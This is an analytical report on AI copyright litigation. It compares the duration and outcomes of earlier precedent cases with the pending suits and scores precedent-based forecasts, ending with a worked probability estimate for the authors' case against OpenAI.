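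EU countries must apply the new rules to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, but some may miss that date. They had until June 2021 to adopt the 2019 copyright directive, and the next month the Commission began proceedings against 23 of the 27 for failing to report that they had fully done so. Delay matters to claimants because a directive does not by itself let one private party sue another. In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person generally has to rely on existing national law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can. The new rules do not bind Britain, where the Consumer Protection Act of 1987 still defines a product as goods or electricity.

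## How long the legal disputes took

Record companies sued Napster in December 1999 and won on appeal fourteen months later. Oracle's suit against Google over Android lasted more than ten years. An insurer, or a start-up deciding whether to buy licences, needs to know which length is more typical.

The table covers ten of the disputes that people use as precedents for AI. The final ruling is the last appellate decision on the question that made the case famous. For *Kelly* and *Perfect 10*, that is the amended opinion.

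| Case | Product launched | Suit filed | First ruling on the merits | Final appellate ruling | Years from suit to final ruling | Changes of winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betamax | 1975 | Nov 1976 | Oct 1979 | Jan 1984 | 7.2 | 2 |
| *Kelly* | By Jan 1999 | Apr 1999 | Dec 1999 | Jul 2003 | 4.3 | 0 |
| *Napster* | Jun 1999 | Dec 1999 | Jul 2000 | Feb 2001 | 1.2 | 0 |
| *Grokster* | 2001 | Oct 2001 | Apr 2003 | Jun 2005 | 3.7 | 1 |
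| *Perfect 10* | Jul 2001 | Nov 2004 | Feb 2006 | Dec 2007 | 3.0 | 1 |
| Google Books | Dec 2004 | Sep 2005 | Nov 2013 | Oct 2015 | 10.1 | 0 |
| *Viacom v. YouTube* | 2005 | Mar 2007 | Jun 2010 | Apr 2012 | 5.1 | 0 |
| *Google v. Oracle* | Oct 2008 | Aug 2010 | May 2012 | Apr 2021 | 10.6 | 4 |
| *Cox* | 1990s | Jul 2018 | Dec 2019 | Mar 2026 | 7.6 | 1 |
| Ross | About 2016 | May 2020 | Feb 2025 | Sep 2026 | 6.4 | 0 |

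The disputes took a median of about 5.7 years and ranged from 1.2 to 10.6 years. People usually quote seven years for Betamax, just over ten for Google Books and a little under four for *Grokster*, and these figures are about right.

The two longest cases were slow for different reasons. In the Google Books case, no judge ruled on fair use for eight years, mostly because the parties spent that time negotiating a settlement and then defending it. In *Google v. Oracle*, the first ruling came in under two years, but appeals courts repeatedly overturned the results.

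*Napster* and *Perfect 10* were the quickest disputes. In both, the plaintiff asked for a preliminary injunction, which forces an early ruling and allows an immediate appeal. The authors and newspapers suing OpenAI did not ask for one, so *Napster* and *Perfect 10* are poor guides to how long their cases will take.

All ten cases reached an appeals court, so the median describes disputes that both sides kept fighting. Most lawsuits never get that far. The record companies' case against LimeWire, for example, settled after almost five years with no appellate ruling on whether the company was liable.

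### How often the winner changed

The winner changed at least once in five of the ten cases. In *Google v. Oracle* it changed four times. Judge Alsup, who later decided *Bartz*, ruled for Google in 2012, and an appeals court reversed him in 2014. The fair use decisions of 2016, 2018 and 2021 each changed the winner again.

*Viacom v. YouTube* is a borderline case. The Second Circuit set aside YouTube's first victory without ruling that Viacom had won, and YouTube then won again in the trial court. Counting this case as a change would bring the total to six out of ten.

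In seven of the ten cases, the side that won the first ruling also came out ahead at the end. Sony and Google did so despite losing on appeal in between. The three exceptions were *Grokster*, *Perfect 10* and *Cox*.

The Supreme Court took four of the ten cases (Betamax, *Grokster*, *Google v. Oracle* and *Cox*) and overturned the appeals court in all four. The justices tend to choose cases they think the lower court got wrong, so these reversals don't mean appellate rulings are usually mistaken. But if the Court agrees to hear Ross's case, that would be a reason to be much less confident in the Third Circuit's ruling.

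Of the early rulings on AI training, only the one in Thomson Reuters v. Ross has been through an appeal, and Thomson Reuters won in both the district court and the appeals court. No appeals court will review Judge Alsup's ruling that Anthropic's training was fair use, because the parties settled, but people will probably keep citing it.

### The suits still running

Most of the AI lawsuits have not ended. These are some of the better-known ones, with their ages as of December 5, 2026.

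| Suit | Filed | Age in years | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Doe v. GitHub* | Nov 2022 | 4.1 | On appeal in August 2026 |
| *Andersen v. Stability AI* | Jan 2023 | 3.9 | In the trial court in August 2026 |
| *Kadrey v. Meta* | Jul 2023 | 3.4 | Meta won on training in 2025, but the judge left a file-sharing claim open |
| *Authors Guild v. OpenAI* | Sep 2023 | 3.2 | Waiting for a summary judgment hearing |
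| *New York Times v. Microsoft* | Dec 2023 | 2.9 | Waiting for a summary judgment hearing |
| *UMG Recordings v. Suno* | Jun 2024 | 2.4 | One of three record companies had settled by August 2026 |
| *Disney v. Midjourney* | Jun 2025 | 1.5 | Motion on contributory infringement pending in October 2026 |

In the oldest of these, *Doe v. GitHub*, programmers are suing GitHub, its owner Microsoft, and OpenAI over an AI coding assistant. In June 2024 the trial judge dismissed their claims about the removal of copyright information, and that December the Ninth Circuit agreed to hear an early appeal, according to the case list kept by ChatGPT Is Eating the World. The appeal was still open twenty months later.

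Leaving out the unfinished suits because nobody knows how long they will last would make AI disputes look much shorter than they are. Suppose two people sue on the same day, and one case will take two years and the other ten. After four years, only the short case has finished, so the average length of finished cases is two years, even though the average for both cases is six.

AI litigation is still at a stage where the finished cases tend to be the short ones. Anthropic settled with the book authors a year after they sued, while slower suits filed in 2022 and 2023 are unfinished. In February 2026, ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026) counted only seven decisions on AI training among 107 suits worldwide.

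Statisticians call unfinished cases like these censored observations. We don't know how long the Authors Guild's suit will take, only that it will take more than 3.2 years. Eight of the ten older disputes lasted longer than that, and the median for those eight was 6.8 years. That is a better starting point for estimating the suit's length than 5.7 years, because the suit has already lasted longer than *Napster* did.

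### How many suits there are

American copyright suits against AI companies numbered 138 on August 29, 2026, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's map of the litigation, *Copyright Suits v. AI Cos* (2026). The blog's count on May 5 was 105, according to beSpacific's *Mark Zuckerberg sued for copyright infringement by Elsevier, book publishers* (2026), so plaintiffs filed an average of more than eight suits a month between those dates.

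There is no equally complete count for December. *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (Harfield, 2026) reports eight new AI copyright suits in November. Adding those to the August figure gives at least 146. That total leaves out September and October, and *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from October 2026* (Guo, 2026) mentions new suits in October without saying how many. If plaintiffs kept filing at the pace of May to August, the total is now about 165.

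Fewer suits are still pending than the August total, which includes Ross, two suits that had settled and at least five that the plaintiffs had dropped. The total also counts cases separately even if a court has since combined them. In April 2025, a dozen similar cases went to Judge Stein in New York (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*), so a single ruling from him could affect many entries on the map.

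Some entries are not about training. The blog included Google's suit against SerpApi, which is about scraping search results, because it resembled another case on the list. The map also includes suits by publishers and record companies against Anna's Archive, a pirate library. The figure of 138 is useful for tracking how much litigation there is, but it shouldn't be read as the number of chances courts will have to rule on fair use.

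### What ends a dispute without an answer

A lawsuit can end with the legal question unresolved, most often because the parties settle. Viacom and YouTube settled after seven years, and the parties in the suit over digital audio tape recorders settled after about a year.

Settlements often include a licence. Universal Music settled with Udio in October 2025, and the two companies agreed to launch a licensed music service. By August 2026, two of the three major record companies had settled with Udio and one had settled with Suno. Each deal leaves fewer plaintiffs to take the fair use question to an appeals court. It also adds to the evidence that a licensing market exists, which could help the remaining plaintiffs.

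A publisher can license its work to one AI company while suing another. News Corp licensed its newspapers to OpenAI in May 2024, and two of its subsidiaries sued Perplexity, an AI search company, five months later. *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (Tobitt, 2026) is a running list of news publishers that have sued AI companies or signed deals with them. A forecaster who follows only the lawsuits will miss many disputes that ended in a payment.

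Sometimes the defendant runs out of money before the case ends. Napster never had a full trial, and Character.AI's bankruptcy may keep some of the remaining claims from reaching a jury. Ross stopped operating in early 2021, blaming the cost of the lawsuit, but unusually kept litigating. The Third Circuit ruled more than five years after customers lost access to the product, so even a complete victory would have come too late to save the business.

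### How long legislatures took

Congress has sometimes acted much faster than the courts. It passed Section 230 nine months after the ruling against Prodigy, and it overrode the Supreme Court's decision on player-piano rolls in about a year. Other laws took longer. Congress regulated digital audio tape recorders in 1992, five years after they went on sale in Japan, and it passed the copyright safe harbours about three years after the Clinton administration's first proposals.

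Congress never settled who was liable in the disputes over video recorders and file sharing. The bills on home recording all failed, as did a 2004 Senate proposal against companies that induce infringement, a year before *Grokster* created a similar rule. These failures belong in the comparison for the same reason as the unfinished lawsuits. Counting only the laws that passed would make Congress look faster than it was.

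European legislators took longer to address text and data mining. The EU adopted its copyright exceptions for the practice in 2019, more than thirteen years after the Authors Guild sued Google over book scanning. The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT appeared, but the European Commission had proposed it in 2021, and legislators added rules for general-purpose models during negotiations.

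Four years after ChatGPT's launch, Congress has not passed a law on whether AI companies may train on copyrighted works. California's law on companion chatbots took effect about three years after the launch. The federal laws that passed quickly mostly followed a court ruling that alarmed an industry, and the 1992 law on audio recorders followed a deal between the two sides. There has been no such ruling or deal on AI training. A Second Circuit ruling against OpenAI would probably give Congress its strongest reason yet to act.

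### When the OpenAI case might reach the higher courts

The same dates can produce a rough forecast for *In re OpenAI*, in three stages.

Stein's own ruling comes first, and the schedule has already slipped a little. In the spring, Cleary Gottlieb expected the case to reach summary judgment in August, but the authors filed their motion on September 4, according to the Authors Guild. Judges Alsup and Chhabria each ruled about three months after the companies filed their motions. Stein has far more parties and has not set a hearing, so a reasonable assumption is that he will rule between February and September 2027.

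The second stage, the appeal, took a median of about 22 months in the ten older disputes, measured from the first ruling on the merits to the first appeals court decision. Excluding the fastest and the slowest, the range was 15 to 26 months. Adding these times to the dates for Stein's ruling gives a Second Circuit decision between May 2028 and November 2029, with spring 2029 as the middle estimate.

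This assumes that the losing side can appeal promptly and that Stein decides fair use without a trial. The losing side normally has to wait until the judge has dealt with every claim, but a judge can ask the appeals court to take an important question early, as Bibas did for Ross in May 2025. Stein might find that the facts about market harm are in dispute and leave them to a jury, which could easily add a year or two.

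One recent order makes a trial on market dilution slightly less likely, because it leaves the plaintiffs with less evidence to put before a jury. In October, Stein excluded a study suggesting that AI books were displacing human-written ones, as Albanese (2026) reports in *Copyright Infringement Lawsuit Against OpenAI Draws More than 50 (Very Illuminating) Amicus*. OpenAI had argued that the study's author failed to disclose a funding conflict. The author denies this, but the plaintiffs did not oppose the exclusion.

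The third stage is the Supreme Court, if it takes the case. In the four older cases that reached the Court, its decision came between ten months and three years after the last appeals court ruling. On that basis, a decision in *In re OpenAI* would come between spring 2029 and late 2032, most likely around 2031. The case would then be almost eight years old, about as old as Betamax and *Cox* were when the Court decided them.

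As a check, adding the 6.8-year median for long-running cases to September 2023 gives mid-2030. That falls between the middle estimates for the two courts, which is about right because half of those cases ended in the Supreme Court.

The biggest uncertainty is whether the parties settle. Given the possibility of a settlement or a trial, a forecaster might give only a 60% chance that the Second Circuit will rule on fair use by the end of 2029. Morrison Foerster (2026), a law firm that represents OpenAI, made a safer prediction last February that 2026 was unlikely to bring final answers on AI training.

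The Supreme Court could also take up AI training sooner through Ross. If the Third Circuit decides early in 2027 not to rehear that case, Ross will have 90 days to ask the Supreme Court to take it, unless it gets an extension. The justices could agree to hear it by the autumn and rule by the summer of 2028, perhaps before the Second Circuit has decided anything about OpenAI. The Court's ruling in another case, *Cox*, has already ended the newspapers' contributory infringement claims.

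## What the hit rate can support

Old rulings give no dates for future events, so they can be judged as forecasts only on who won the later cases and which rule decided them. The table lists seventeen predictions that later cases have tested. The verdicts are this report's own, and "arguable" marks those that a reasonable lawyer might decide the other way. "Right" in the last column means the court decided the case mainly for the reason the precedent suggested.

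| Precedent | Prediction | Later case | Result | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betamax (1984) | Substantial lawful uses protect a company from liability for its customers' copying | *Napster* (2001) | Wrong | Wrong (arguable) |
| Betamax | Same | *Grokster* (2005) | Wrong | Wrong |
| Betamax | Same | *Cox* (2026) | Right | Right |
| Betamax | Same | New York Times claim over ChatGPT's users (2026) | Right (arguable) | Right (arguable) |
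| *Grokster* (2005) | A company that courts infringing users and profits from them is liable | LimeWire (2010) | Right | Right |
| *Grokster* | Same | isoHunt (2013) | Right | Right |
| *Grokster* | Same | YouTube (2013) | Wrong | Wrong |
| *Kelly* (2003) | A search engine may copy whole works if what it shows cannot replace them | *Perfect 10* (2007) | Right | Right |
| *Kelly* | Same | Google Books (2015) | Right | Right |
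| Google Books (2015) | Copying whole works is fair unless the public sees enough of them to replace them | *TVEyes* (2018) | Right | Right |
| Google Books | Same | *VHT v. Zillow* (2019) | Right | Right |
| Google Books | Same | *Hachette* (2024) | Right | Right |
| Google Books | Same | Ross (2026) | Wrong | Wrong |
| Google Books | Same | *Bartz*, on training (2025) | Right (arguable) | Right |
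| Google Books | Same | *Kadrey* (2025) | Right | Wrong (arguable) |
| Search-era rulings on harmful information | Section 230 protects a company whose automated system gives people harmful information | *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025) | Right | Wrong |
| Search-era rulings on harmful information | Same | *Bouck v. Meta* (2026) | Right (arguable) | Wrong |

The precedents picked the winner in 13 of the 17 cases and the rule in 10.

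Three of the 13 wins are doubtful: *Bartz* because of the piracy settlement, the Times claim because the newspaper dropped it before a judge had to decide, and *Bouck* because Meta won under a securities statute. Counting all three as misses would lower the hit rate to 10 of 17.

The hit rate depends as much on how the predictions are worded as on the verdicts. The narrower reading of *Betamax* would count *Napster* as a hit but *Cox* and the Times claim as misses, and the broad reading of Google Books would add one or two misses.

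The choice of cases also affects the hit rate. The list leaves out suits that settled before a final ruling, decisions on embedded pictures, where courts in different regions disagreed, and European cases, which rest on different statutes. Including *HathiTrust* and the Turnitin case, both of which a forecast based on *Kelly* would have gotten right, would make the count 15 of 19.

### How much seventeen cases can prove

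Suppose a set of precedents had been right in 5 of 8 cases. A common way to estimate the underlying hit rate is to treat every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely at first, then adjust for the results. This has the same effect as adding one hit and one miss, so the best estimate is 6 out of 10, or 60%. The uncertainty is large, with a 90% chance that the true rate is between about 35% and 83%.

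For winners, the table has 13 hits out of 17, and the same method gives an estimate of 74% with a 90% range of 56% to 88%. For rules, it has 10 hits out of 17, which gives an estimate of 58% and a range of 39% to 76%. Taken at face value, the record shows that precedents predict winners better than chance, but it doesn't show that they do so for rules.

Beating a coin flip is a weak test, though. Someone who knew no law and always predicted a win for the company being sued would have been right in 9 of the 17 cases, four fewer than the predictions based on precedent.

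In each of the four misses, a fact or statute that the precedent did not cover changed the result, and a forecaster could have known about it before the ruling. Napster ran an index, Grokster had courted Napster's users, YouTube had a statutory safe harbour, and Ross was trying to take Westlaw's customers.

### Scoring an 80% forecast

Someone who thought Google Books had largely settled the question might have given AI training an 80% chance of being ruled fair use in each of *Ross*, *Bartz* and *Kadrey*. That forecast gets a Brier score of 0.64 for *Ross*, where Ross lost, and 0.04 for each of the other two, where Anthropic and Meta won on training. The average is 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%.

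Some lawyers would exclude Ross. *Training on Trial*, Bruni's article on AI training, omits it because Ross had built a specialised research tool, not a generative model. Without Ross, the forecaster's score improves from 0.24 to 0.04, which looks excellent. The distinction is real, and a forecaster could have drawn it in 2020, when Thomson Reuters sued, but drawing it only after Ross lost removes a miss from the record.

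Counting *Bartz* as a mixed result has the opposite effect. If a mixed result counts as one half, the 80% forecast scores 0.09 on *Bartz* and its three-case average rises to 0.26. The forecaster who always says 50% scores zero on *Bartz* and averages 0.17. So one debatable decision about how to record a case can change which forecaster looks better.

Three cases are also too few to show whether 80% was a sensible number, because the results fit true chances of 50%, 60% and 80% about equally well. If the cases were independent and each company had an 80% chance of winning, exactly two of the three would win 38% of the time. The figure is 43% if each had a 60% chance, and 38% if each had a 50% chance.

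The forecaster could have done much better by distinguishing between the cases. Lowering only the Ross forecast to 50%, because Ross competed directly with Westlaw, would have reduced the average to 0.11.

### Why famous cases are a poor sample

People remember cases that were close or had a surprising result. The law professor Barton Beebe has analysed 579 federal opinions on fair use from 1978 to 2019, most of them obscure. Between 2006 and 2019, appeals courts reversed the trial judge in 27% of their fair use opinions. In five of the ten famous disputes whose timing the previous section compared, the winner changed at least once. These figures measure slightly different things, but the famous cases seem to have been less stable than ordinary ones.

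Ordinary judges also do not always follow the famous rulings. The Supreme Court rejected the *Betamax* presumption against commercial copying in 1994, but Beebe found 37 later opinions that cited it as if it were still valid, 26 of them written after 2005.

Settlement removes cases from the record too. George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued in 1984 that when both sides can see who will win, they usually settle and save the legal fees. The cases that reach judgment should then be mostly those that could go either way. *The Predictable Court* (Stiglitz, 2026) tested this with an AI model trained to forecast Supreme Court decisions. Most of its predicted chances of reversal were a little above 50%, and few cases looked like certain losers, which broadly supports the theory. But the justices choose their own cases, so the result is weaker evidence about trial courts.

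Anthropic fought over training, where it had good arguments, and settled over the pirated library, which is roughly what Priest and Klein would expect. A tally of judgments leaves out the settlement payment.

The hit rate also leaves out lawsuits that were never filed because a precedent deterred them. This makes the precedent look less useful than it is, while hindsight makes it look more useful, and there is no good way to tell which effect is larger.

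The seventeen cases are not independent either. The Times dropped its claim because of *Cox*, so the two are nearly one event. Two judges of the same court decided *Bartz* and *Kadrey* within two days, after reading the same precedents. Six rows depend on one opinion by Judge Leval. If the seventeen cases carry only as much information as eight independent ones, a similar record would be about 6 hits out of 8. The 90% range then widens to 45–90%, and coin flips would do at least as well about one time in seven.

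### Counts of ordinary fair use cases

Larger studies avoid some of these problems by counting every reported decision. Beebe's figures give several possible base rates for a fair use defence.

| Group of opinions | Share that found fair use |
|---|---|
| Final opinions in all 435 cases | 38% |
| Final opinions from courts in the Second Circuit | 42% |
| Opinions where the defendant copied the whole work | 41% |
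| Final opinions that spent at least 40% of their words on fair use | About 50% |
| Opinions since 1994 that found the use transformative | 96% |

The 38% success rate includes defendants who had little to lose by adding a weak fair use defence. Judges reject those defences quickly, so the rate rises to about half among opinions that discuss fair use at length. The difference in the rate between the Second Circuit and the rest of the country is small enough to be due to chance.

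The 96% is 75 of 78 opinions. Liu's *An Empirical Study of Transformative Use in Copyright Law* (2019), which coded 260 decisions on 83 variables, found a similar rate of 94%. Asay's *Empirically Assessing Copyright Law* (2022) looked at 417 opinions and also found that the party that wins on transformative use usually wins the case.

The agreement among the three studies is weaker evidence than it seems, because they count many of the same opinions. They also share the problem of relying on the judge's own label. Liu found that courts disagree widely about what "transformative" means, and concluded that the doctrine had not made fair use more predictable. The link between a finding of transformative use and success has also been weaker in the past. According to Travis, in *Reliable Sources?*, later work by Matthew Sag put the success rate after such a finding as low as 57% for 1996 to 2001.

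Sag's *Predicting Fair Use* (2012) avoided the problem by using only facts that the parties could see before trial. The study covered more than 280 district court cases from 1978 to 2011. The average defendant had a predicted 38% chance of winning on fair use. A "creative shift", Sag's measurable stand-in for transformative use, raised the chance to 62%. It rose to 68% if the defendant had also copied only part of the work, and to 87% if both were true and the plaintiff was a person rather than a company.

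AI companies copy whole works, so they don't get the benefit of partial copying. But the finding about plaintiffs, which Beebe's data support, seems to fit three AI cases. Anthropic and Meta won on training against individual authors, while Ross lost to a large company. This may be because individuals have less money to spend on proving market harm, which the authors in *Kadrey* failed to do. If so, the authors suing OpenAI are not typical individual plaintiffs, because they have the Authors Guild's backing and are suing alongside newspapers.

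Purpose and market harm might favor opposite sides in a chatbot case. In Beebe's data, this happened in only 44 of the 579 opinions. The court's conclusion matched the market factor in half of those 44 and the purpose factor in 36%. In the rest, the court left the facts for trial.

All these counts predate the stricter test in *Warhol*. They may have been out of date even before then, because Neil Netanel found that defendants won much more often as courts took up transformative use. But Beebe, with more years of data, found no clear trend.

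### Forecasting the Supreme Court

Researchers have tested legal forecasts most carefully at the Supreme Court, where outcomes are public and arrive every year. Four researchers, including Theodore Ruger and Pauline Kim, tried to predict every case of the term that began in October 2002, and published their forecasts before the justices heard argument. *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decision Making* (Martin, Quinn and colleagues, 2004) describes this test.

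One set of predictions came from a statistical model built from the 628 cases that the same nine justices had already decided. The model used six crude facts about each new case, such as which circuit it came from, what kind of party had appealed, and whether the ruling below was liberal or conservative. The other set came from 83 experts, 71 academics and 12 appellate lawyers, who each predicted cases in their own field and could read whatever they liked.

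The model got 75% of the 68 cases right, while 59% of the experts' predictions were right. The experts were slightly better at predicting individual votes, but they did badly on Justice O'Connor, whose vote often decided the case.

The experts said they had put great weight on earlier Supreme Court opinions, while the model used no information about what any opinion said. Martin and colleagues suggest that the model benefited from weighting all 628 cases equally, whereas lawyers concentrate on a few leading ones. That is a reason to doubt forecasts of AI liability based on *Betamax* and Google Books. Close reading still helped with narrow, technical questions. When the Court had to decide whether some statutory wording kept a lawsuit in state court, all three experts correctly predicted a unanimous decision to affirm, and the model predicted a 5–4 reversal.

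A model that beats experts in one term may not keep doing so. Stiglitz applied a slightly adapted version of the same model to the term that began in October 2024, and it got 72% of cases right, compared with 73% for always guessing reversal.

*A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court* (Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, 2016) presents a model intended to be more durable. It predicted about 28,000 decisions from 1816 to 2015, using only information available before each one, and was right 70.2% of the time. Guessing whichever outcome had been more common over the previous ten years was right 67.5% of the time. Over so many cases the improvement is real, but it is small. The model did less well relative to simple rules on the recent Court under Chief Justice Roberts.

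Base rates are hard to beat partly because the Court reverses so often. According to Feldman (2026), the side that asks for review has historically won at least 66% of the time.

### AI forecasters and forecasting platforms

Stiglitz's own model did better than any of these. It was trained on fifteen years of briefs, lower court opinions and oral arguments, and it correctly predicted 82% of the cases in the 2024 term. A website that pools human predictions got 76% right, even though people could read commentary and wait until just before the decision, while the model's predictions were final after oral argument.

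The Court decided fewer than sixty cases in that term, so the model's lead over the crowd amounts to three or four cases, and its lead over always guessing "reverse" to about five. Its probabilities are more persuasive. On individual votes it had a Brier score of 0.17. Stiglitz compares this with 0.35 for predicting reversal on every vote with certainty, but that baseline is easy to beat. Giving every vote a 65% chance of reversal, the actual rate, would have scored about 0.23.

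Stillwell and Harrington (2026), in *Predicting the Court*, asked four general-purpose language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to predict every argued case of the following term, which included *Cox*. They found that the usual accuracy figures overstated the models' ability. Much of the success on individual votes came from knowing which justices are conservative and which are liberal. The models also predicted too many ideological splits, especially in politically prominent cases that the Court decided on narrow technical grounds. Copyright cases seldom divide judges by party. Beebe found no relation between judges' politics and their fair use rulings, so the models' main source of skill would help little in predicting the AI suits.

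Language models tested on old cases may also use information from after the supposed date of the forecast. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) illustrates this with a Social Security case from 2018. Two methods led the model to assign a probability of zero to an outcome that did not happen, but the model was using information from about two weeks after the forecast date. With a stricter method that blocked later court records, its estimate was 15%. Legal cases had less of this leakage on average than the other subjects in the test. But asking a current model to predict *Grokster* from *Betamax* would mostly show that its training data included *Grokster*.

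Public forecasting platforms avoid that problem by recording predictions before the event. In the *2025-26 Supreme Court "SCOTUSbot" Forecasting Challenge* (2025), the forecasting website Good Judgment Open and *The Economist* invited people to compete with language models at predicting several Supreme Court cases from the term that began in October 2025.

Such questions need careful wording. Suppose a platform had asked in 2024 whether an American court would reject fair use for AI training by the end of 2025. The answer would have been yes by February 2025, because of Ross. A forecaster who had chatbots in mind and answered no, correctly expecting Anthropic and Meta to win on training, would have scored badly.

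### A forecast for the authors' suit against OpenAI

A forecaster can combine these kinds of evidence by starting from a base rate and adjusting it, first for the closest precedents and then for the facts of the case. The authors' suit against OpenAI is a good example because Judge Stein has not ruled.

The question might be whether the judge's first fair use decision will hold that training on the authors' books was fair use. If he sends the issue to a jury, that counts as a no. A separate ruling against OpenAI over pirated copies would not change the answer.

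The adjustments are easiest to make in odds. A 45% chance of winning means odds of 45 to 55, or 0.82. Evidence that doubles the odds raises them to 1.64, or a 62% chance.

| Step | Evidence | Multiply the odds by | Chance of fair use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 41% where the defendant copied whole works, about 50% for seriously argued defences | | 45% |
| Precedents for OpenAI | Google Books, *Bartz* and *Kadrey* | 2 | 62% |
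| Precedent against | Ross | 0.8 | 57% |
| Case facts | Output, market evidence, sources of the books | 0.9 | 54% |

*Google Books* binds Judge Stein, but Google's tool did not write anything. *Bartz* and *Kadrey* concern almost exactly the use before him, but they don't bind him, and together they count as little more than one piece of evidence. The three rulings justify one large adjustment, not three separate ones. *Ross* is a later, appellate ruling, but it involved a direct competitor and a system that generated no text.

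The facts are mixed but slightly favour the authors. OpenAI has evidence that its models rarely reproduce the plaintiffs' books, and the authors can no longer rely on their study of AI books displacing human ones. But the authors are pressing market dilution much harder than the plaintiffs in *Kadrey* did, the *Texaco* ruling lets Stein count some lost licence fees, and some of OpenAI's books came from pirate sites. There is also a fair chance that Stein will want a jury to decide about market harm.

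The result is about 55%. The multipliers are judgements, and another forecaster could reasonably choose different ones. Leaving the precedents for OpenAI unadjusted would give 37%, and applying a multiplier of 3 to them would give 64%.

Someone who relied on Google Books alone might still put OpenAI's chance of winning at 80%. That forecast scores 0.04 if OpenAI wins and 0.64 if it loses, while a 55% forecast scores 0.20 if it wins and 0.30 if it loses. On average, 80% is the better forecast only if OpenAI's true chance is above 67.5%.

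Precedents have predicted who wins better than they have predicted the rule a court adopts, so forecasters should predict the rule separately. A useful question is whether Judge Stein will hold that competition from AI-generated books can count as market harm even when those books copy nothing. A forecaster could put the probability close to 50%, because Judges Alsup and Chhabria disagreed on this question and neither's ruling binds him.

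New events should change the numbers. If the Third Circuit agrees to rehear Ross, it will normally set aside the September ruling. Removing that step from the table raises OpenAI's chance to about 60%. If the Supreme Court takes the case instead, the September ruling will stand in the meantime, but by Feldman's figure Ross would be the favourite to overturn it, even though it lost in both lower courts.
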